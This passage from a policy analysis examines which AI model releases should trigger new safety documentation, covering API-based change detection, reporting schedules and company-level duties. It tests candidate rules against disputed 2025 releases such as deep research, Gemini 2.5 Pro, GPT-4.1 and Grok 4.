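A dated name doesn't prove much by itself either, because the company supplies it and outsiders can't check it. A content hash is stronger evidence. It is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if the files do. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model with one, and Abraham and Bucknall say that an evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the host is serving an identical model. AI companies could print a hash in each system card without revealing the weights, though the public would still have to trust that the company's servers were running those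 files. An auditor with access to the servers could check that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessments of leading AI companies, and this check would fit well in one.

Contracts can also hinder outside checks of a company's claims. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read to do so. Cohere, which earned the largest share of the points available to it, explicitly forbids using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. Any trigger that relies on outside checks should come with this protection, since otherwise the only people able to show that a developer missed a trigger might break their contract by doing so.

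An outsider who wants to measure a capability delta also needs access to the old model to test both versions, but the developer may have withdrawn the old one by then. The safest approach is to run a fixed set of benchmarks and safety prompts on the day a system card comes out and save the answers.

### Detecting a change through the API

Outsiders can't afford to rerun a full set of tests every day, but they can use a cheap test to detect when a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several possible tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the tester averages several samples.

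The test then calculates a score, which is the mean of the absolute changes in each token's average. Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.4, −1.6 and −3.0 in one week and −0.5, −1.4 and −3.3 in the next. The changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the score is 0.2. To check whether chance could explain this score, the tester repeatedly shuffles the samples from both weeks into two random groups and recalculates it. If random groups rarely produce a score of 0.2 or more, the model has probably changed.

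Most APIs don't return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) got them from only 23% of the working endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models. They therefore developed a method that needs only the model's answers, which involves searching for short prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

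The method sends five of these prompts three times each. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to one prompt a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is poor evidence. But it will do so on all five prompts only about once in a thousand tests.

In both papers, the researchers tested their methods on open models they had altered by known amounts, for instance with a few steps of fine-tuning. They measured accuracy as how often a method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

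| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Prompts with tied answers | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Comparing samples of answers at the lowest randomness setting | 0.88 | $67 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first and last rows come from the 2025 paper and the other two come from the 2026 paper, which used more models and a wider range of changes. This hardly matters, given how much the costs differ. A university group could monitor hundreds of models with either of the cheap methods.

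A test with an accuracy of 0.9 could still raise many false alarms when used for constant monitoring. Hourly checks add up to 8,760 a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms a year for each model. In live use, the researchers set much stricter conditions. With log probabilities, they reported a change only if the score was at least 1.0 and far above the endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in a little over four months, but may have missed many smaller ones.

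The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method based on tied answers found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

These results provide little evidence about the most advanced models. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in models with open weights, often served by companies that hadn't developed them. The later paper's survey of 131 endpoints left out the more expensive ones. It found usable prompts on up to 78% of the endpoints it tried. But the method fails if a model reasons before answering and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. The method also isn't designed for consumer chatbots, where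 users generally can't control the randomness setting.

A company could evade these tests by recognising the monitoring prompts and returning the old answers, though it would risk serious embarrassment if caught. Companies can also block the tests unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 output tokens, which made one-token tests impossible there.

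The more basic limitation is that a detected change isn't necessarily an important one. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is far too small to need an addendum, and new chips or software can also set it off. It can't show that a capability or drift trigger was met. It is better suited to checking the developer's log. If the test detects a change on March 3 and the log has no entry for that week, outsiders can ask the developer about that change and have a good reason to rerun the larger tests. The log has to include changes to chips and serving software, or harmless maintenance will look suspicious.

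### Reports at fixed intervals

Requiring reports on fixed dates can avoid arguments about which updates matter. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this with its six-month updates. Anyone can see whether a public report has arrived on time, whatever the developer calls its releases.

Reporting on a schedule makes safety information less timely. If reports are due every six months and releases are spread evenly, people will use a new model for three months on average before its report appears. If a developer launches a model the day after a report is due, the wait is almost six months. By then, the developer may have replaced the model, and the report can't influence the decision to release it.

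Shorter intervals reduce the delay but produce more reports that contain little. Quarterly reports would halve the average wait to six weeks, which is still long for a model that might help someone make a weapon. Fixed dates therefore work best as a backup to triggers. Triggers should cover releases that look important at the time, and the scheduled report should cover any that the triggers miss.

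### Duties attached to the company

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies, and their sample wording covers those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators often supervise a bank as a whole for this reason, but they approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory.

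They argue that nobody can define a "new model" well, because developers make products by fine-tuning existing models, combining them and adding software to them. If every small adjustment counts as a new model, the paperwork becomes unworkable, but a definition that counts fewer changes may miss the ones that matter. Under their proposal, a covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

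This approach would stop companies from avoiding disclosure by saying that a release was only an update. It would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as poor protection of research secrets. But "substantial" is as vague here as it is in California's law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capabilities and risks would remain hard. A company acting in good faith would need something like the capability, drift and component tests to know when to report between the fixed dates.

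Company-based duties also miss developers below the spending threshold. Splitting a large company into several small ones to avoid the rule probably wouldn't work, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may become cheap enough for small firms to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

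Readers could also lose information, because a report on a company's systems in general may not show a hospital whether the particular model it uses has weaker safeguards than last month's version. For model specs, which describe how a developer wants its models to behave, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest letting developers group their models however they like, as long as an up-to-date public spec covers every model they offer. If the same rule applied to system cards, anyone could compare a developer's price list with its published cards and find any model without one. Deciding whether a card was still up to date would again require measuring how much the model had changed.

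## How each test handles the disputed releases of 2025

In 2025, critics accused three AI companies of releasing major models or products without timely safety documentation. The table lists four disputed releases and, for comparison, GPT-5.1, which came with a short addendum.

| Release | First public access | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2 | System card, February 25 | 23 days |
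| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March | Six-page model card, April 16 | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14 | No separate system card | Does not apply |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9 | Model card, August 20 | Six weeks |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | November 12 | Four-page addendum, November 12 | None |

### What each company did, and its defence

Deep research spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report. OpenAI built it on an early version of o3 and first offered it to subscribers paying $200 a month. Willison (2025) noted in *Deep research System Card* that OpenAI began offering it to $20-a-month subscribers on February 25, the date on the card.

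In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI writes that it finished safety tests and governance reviews before the first launch, then did more testing before the wider release. Further testing is a good reason to widen access slowly, but it doesn't explain why the first users had no card. Deep research was the first model OpenAI had rated "medium" risk in cybersecurity. If the company knew this by the February 2 launch, it could have published a short card then and added the later results.

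Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model while advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* points out that the announcement didn't mention safety. On April 2, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The model card appeared two weeks later.

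Gülen (2025) explains in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google's policy was to publish technical reports only for models past the experimental stage. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It also said in the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". By May 9, Google had replaced that sentence with a general statement that it might update its model cards. A longer report followed in late June.

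An OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's reason was that o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. The company released those two models two days after GPT-4.1, with a full system card that placed both below its High danger threshold.

This is some reassurance about GPT-4.1, since a weaker model is less likely to cross a danger threshold. But *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) notes that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so the older model's safety results weren't enough to show that GPT-4.1 was safe. Customers also couldn't learn from the o3 card how well GPT-4.1 refused dangerous requests, and SplxAI found a problem in that area.

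xAI offered the least explanation. It didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI also reported that its safeguards stopped nearly all harmful requests, but it tested the versions available in August. By then, it had changed the system prompt, after Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The card therefore doesn't show how safe the version launched in July was.

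For GPT-5.1, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 card. The addendum listed new safety scores beside those of earlier models and referred to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards. OpenAI kept GPT-5.1 at High for biology and chemistry, and found no plausible chance that it would reach High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The addendum was less detailed than a full card, but OpenAI published it on launch day.

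### Applying the tests

The comparison uses five rules. The first requires a document for every release of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The second requires one for a clear gain in capability over the documented model that users are moving from, with three ECI points as a guide. The third applies to new tools or modalities, and the fourth to any release that the developer offers to at least a million people. The fifth applies SB 53's wording as if the law had been in force throughout 2025.

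"Caught" means the best evidence suggests a rule would have required a document at launch. "Missed" means it probably wouldn't have, which isn't always a fault in the rule.

| Rule | Deep research | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Clear gain in capability | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
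| New tool or modality | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Offered to a million people | Cannot be determined | Caught | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Caught |
| SB 53 | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Caught | Cannot be determined |

#### Training compute and SB 53

The first row is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI includes o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 in a list of models above 10^25 operations, but calls these entries speculative and gives no figures. It inferred from the models' performance and the hardware the companies had that they were above the threshold. Deep research used an early version of o3, so its answer depends on the estimate for that model.

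That GPT-5.1 exceeds the threshold is also an inference. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so GPT-5.1 would fall below the threshold only if it took about a quarter as much compute or less, which seems unlikely for a newer flagship.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer's further training can count as part of the same model, so OpenAI might only have had to update an older report for some of these releases.

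SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times higher, and only Grok 4 clearly passes it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. In its analysis of the model's resources, it estimates that training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and achieves 40% of that, the total is 3.5 × 10^26. The total would fall below 10^26 only if the chips achieved less than about 11% of their peak.

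The estimate of chip-hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague. Its launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes training with "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". If the quoted phrase referred to all training, Grok 4 would have needed more than 4.6 × 10^27 operations, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. It more plausibly refers to reinforcement learning alone.

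Deep research probably falls below California's threshold. If OpenAI started from a base model about as large as GPT-4o, later training would have had to add more than 6.2 × 10^25 operations, 1.6 times the original amount, to pass 10^26. But OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so outsiders can't rule out that it added that much. The evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 is weaker still.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that GPT-5.1 was below the threshold too, since Epoch AI had put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. But its estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate was too low by that factor, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, and GPT-5 could be above or below the threshold. If GPT-5.1 exceeded the threshold, OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the model was "substantially modified".

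SB 53 would have weakened two of the companies' defences, provided the models were above the threshold. Google's "experimental" label wouldn't have helped much, because Google had opened the model to the public. OpenAI couldn't have relied on GPT-4.1 being weaker than o3 either, because only training compute would have counted.

#### Gains in capability

Deep research showed the clearest gain. OpenAI reported in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that deep research correctly answered 26.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, compared with 9.1% for o1. The test had about 3,000 questions, so the margin of error on this 17.5-point gain is about 2 points. Deep research could browse and run code during the test and o1 couldn't, but customers who bought deep research got those abilities too.

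Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why the choice of baseline matters. Epoch AI gives it 144.6 on the ECI, 2 points more than o1, the best earlier model in Epoch's series. Combining the published margins puts the difference between about −0.3 and 5.1 points. If the rule compared each release with the best model on the market, Google could have argued that the gain was too small or too uncertain to count.

Google would have had much more trouble arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to its own earlier models. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reports a "significantly enhanced" base model and better coding than Gemini 2.0 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked first in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers. These results were available in spring 2025, whereas the ECI scores here are later estimates.

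GPT-4.1's cell is the most contested in the table because the answer depends on which earlier model is the baseline. OpenAI itself compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o and advertised a 21.4-point gain in fixing software bugs. But OpenAI had also documented GPT-4.5 in February. Epoch AI judged GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4.5 but did not state by how much, so with that baseline the answer would be "cannot be determined". If the baseline were OpenAI's best reasoning model, the rule would not cover GPT-4.1.

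GPT-4o is the fairest baseline for GPT-4.1 because GPT-4.1 was an improved replacement for it at a practical price. A customer deciding whether to switch would want to know what had changed from the model they were using. But OpenAI had three plausible baselines, so a rule would have to name one in advance.

A test that compares a release with the last documented one may not work for Grok 4, because Fortune found no public safety report for earlier versions of Grok either. If a developer has never documented a release, the rule should require a full report by default. In any case, xAI itself described Grok 4's dual-use capabilities, which can help with both legitimate work and weapons, as "a large step up from prior generation models" in its model card.

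GPT-5.1 is the only one of the five that the capability rule misses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores it within about a point of GPT-5. OpenAI's addendum was still useful because it showed that some safety scores had fallen. GPT-5.1 Thinking gave acceptable answers in 74.7% of difficult conversations involving harassment, down from 81.5% for GPT-5 Thinking.

The addendum also shows that whether a model's safety scores appear to improve can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in all 13 categories of difficult conversation. Compared with the October version, it did worse on mental health (88.3% against 94.4%) and emotional reliance (94.5% against 98.6%). OpenAI published both comparisons, but the August figures alone could have given the impression that nothing had got worse.

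#### Tools, modalities and reach

The tools rule covers deep research because it could browse many websites and run code in a single task. The rule also covers Grok 4 because xAI trained that model, unlike Grok 3, to use tools (*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*). In xAI's own tests, access to tools raised Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 25.4% to 38.6%, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*.

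Gemini 2.5 Pro is a closer call. Google described it as the next model in a series that could already reason and handle several kinds of input, so it doesn't clearly add a tool or modality. A checklist that included reasoning budgets might have covered it if customers could make the model reason for longer than Google had tested before. GPT-5.1 Instant raises the same question because it could decide when to reason before answering. GPT-4.1 was mainly a better model for existing uses.

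The reach rule depends on figures that the companies mostly kept private. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, and ChatGPT had far more than a million users when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. But OpenAI first limited deep research to its most expensive subscription. xAI offered Grok 4 to subscribers and API customers but did not give the number of either in its announcement.

The reach rule would have applied to GPT-4.1 by May at the latest, when OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users the main model and free users GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI's schedule for deep research resembled a reach rule, since it published the system card when it released the product to many more people.

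### Was the rule missing, or did the company break it?

Documentation that a release should have may be missing because no rule requires it (a failure of criterion), or late or missing because the developer didn't follow a rule that does (a failure of compliance). A better test fixes only the first kind of failure, so it matters which promises applied in 2025.

At the White House in July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies pledged to publish reports for major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others promised to disclose what their frontier models could do and how they had assessed the risks. Both promises were voluntary, and xAI had made only the Seoul one.

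| Release | Kind of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Mostly compliance | It set a record on Humanity's Last Exam, but the card came 23 days late |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly compliance | Google advertised it as better than its rivals, but published three weeks late |
| GPT-4.1 | Criterion | The promises covered the most advanced models, and stronger ones existed |
| Grok 4 | Compliance | xAI had promised disclosure and called the model the world's most intelligent |
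| GPT-5.1 | None | OpenAI published an addendum at launch |

The companies' promises were vague about timing, so Google could say that a preview wasn't yet a full release, and OpenAI could say that deep research was a product in limited release. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of a "breach of trust" over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. Those changes would have removed the ambiguity but not guaranteed that Google complied. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

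Google's promise of one technical report per model family left another gap. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that these reports might leave out versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. If Google followed this policy exactly and a risky variant still went undocumented, the criterion would be at fault.

Grok 4 is the clearest failure of compliance. Four of the five rules would have covered it, but xAI had already made a promise that it didn't keep at launch. A more sensitive benchmark or a longer checklist would have made no difference, but a deadline with a penalty might have. SB 53 would have required the report by July 9, and xAI would have risked a fine for missing that date if its group's 2024 revenue made it a large developer.

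Compliance improved later in the year, even though SB 53 hadn't taken effect. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers an efficiency-focused model, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers a lighter update. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the Gemini 3 Pro card under November 18, the day the model came out. Public criticism and approaching legal duties in California and the EU may have helped, but the dates alone can't show which mattered most.

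Disputes about compliance continued after SB 53 came into force. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleging that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control over AI. A better test for deciding which releases need documentation wouldn't resolve this dispute, because it is about whether OpenAI published the documentation required of it.

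### Which rules catch the most?

If the estimates are right, the 10^25 rule covers all five releases, more than any other rule. But it does so by requiring a document for every released version of a large model, so a minor correction to Gemini 2.5 Pro is treated the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Among the rules based on a change in the model or its tools, the capability rule covers the most, with all four disputed releases.

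Any pair that includes the 10^25 rule catches the four disputed releases, as does any pair that includes the capability rule if GPT-4o is the baseline for GPT-4.1. Pairing the tools and reach rules catches deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 at launch, but may not catch GPT-4.1 until it is added to ChatGPT in May. To catch these four and GPT-5.1 at launch, a pair must include the 10^25 rule or combine the capability and reach rules.

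A rule that also caught every routine update would be much less useful. Nobody can reliably count how many routine updates each rule would have caught in 2025, because release notes rarely include the scores and user numbers needed to apply the rules. The table instead covers seven smaller changes from that year with enough public information to attempt an answer. They aren't a random sample, and notable changes are probably overrepresented.

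| Change in 2025 | Clear gain in capability | New tool or modality |
|---|---|---|
| Operator moves from GPT-4o to o3 (May) | Caught | Missed |
| Codex gains internet access (June) | Missed | Caught |
| Codex gains voice dictation (June) | Missed | Missed |
| Codex can revise a pull request (June) | Missed | Missed |
| Grok 4 Fast (September) | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-5 Instant update (October) | Cannot be determined | Missed |
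| Grok 4.1 (November) | Cannot be determined | Missed |

The capability and tools tests together cover two of the seven disputed releases and may cover two more. Both of the releases they definitely cover deserved a safety document. Voice dictation doesn't count as a new modality because the model still received text. Grok 4 Fast doesn't count as more capable because xAI described its reasoning as close to Grok 4's, at lower cost.

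Any pair of tests that includes the 10^25 rule would probably cover at least six of the seven releases, including the dictation feature. Only Grok 4 Fast is in serious doubt, because xAI hasn't disclosed its training compute. The capability and reach tests together would cover the Operator change and the October update to GPT-5 Instant. Whether they covered the other five would depend on how many people each company offered the change to.

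Capability and tools are therefore the best pair of tests for finding releases that need new documentation, and a compute threshold of 10^25 operations is a sensible way to decide which models they should cover. A release would need a new document only if the model is above the threshold and either its capability or its tools have changed enough. This rule would still catch all four disputed releases, and most of the seven smaller changes would need only a log entry.

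This combination's two weak points are GPT-4.1's disputed baseline and GPT-5.1's lower safety scores. Comparing refusals and other safety behaviour, as Abraham and Bucknall propose, would help with both. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score on self-harm requests that included images fell from 97.6% to 93.6%, so a rule requiring an addendum for a drop of two points or more would have applied. The same rule might have applied to GPT-4.1 before launch if OpenAI's tests had found the weakness that SplxAI later reported.
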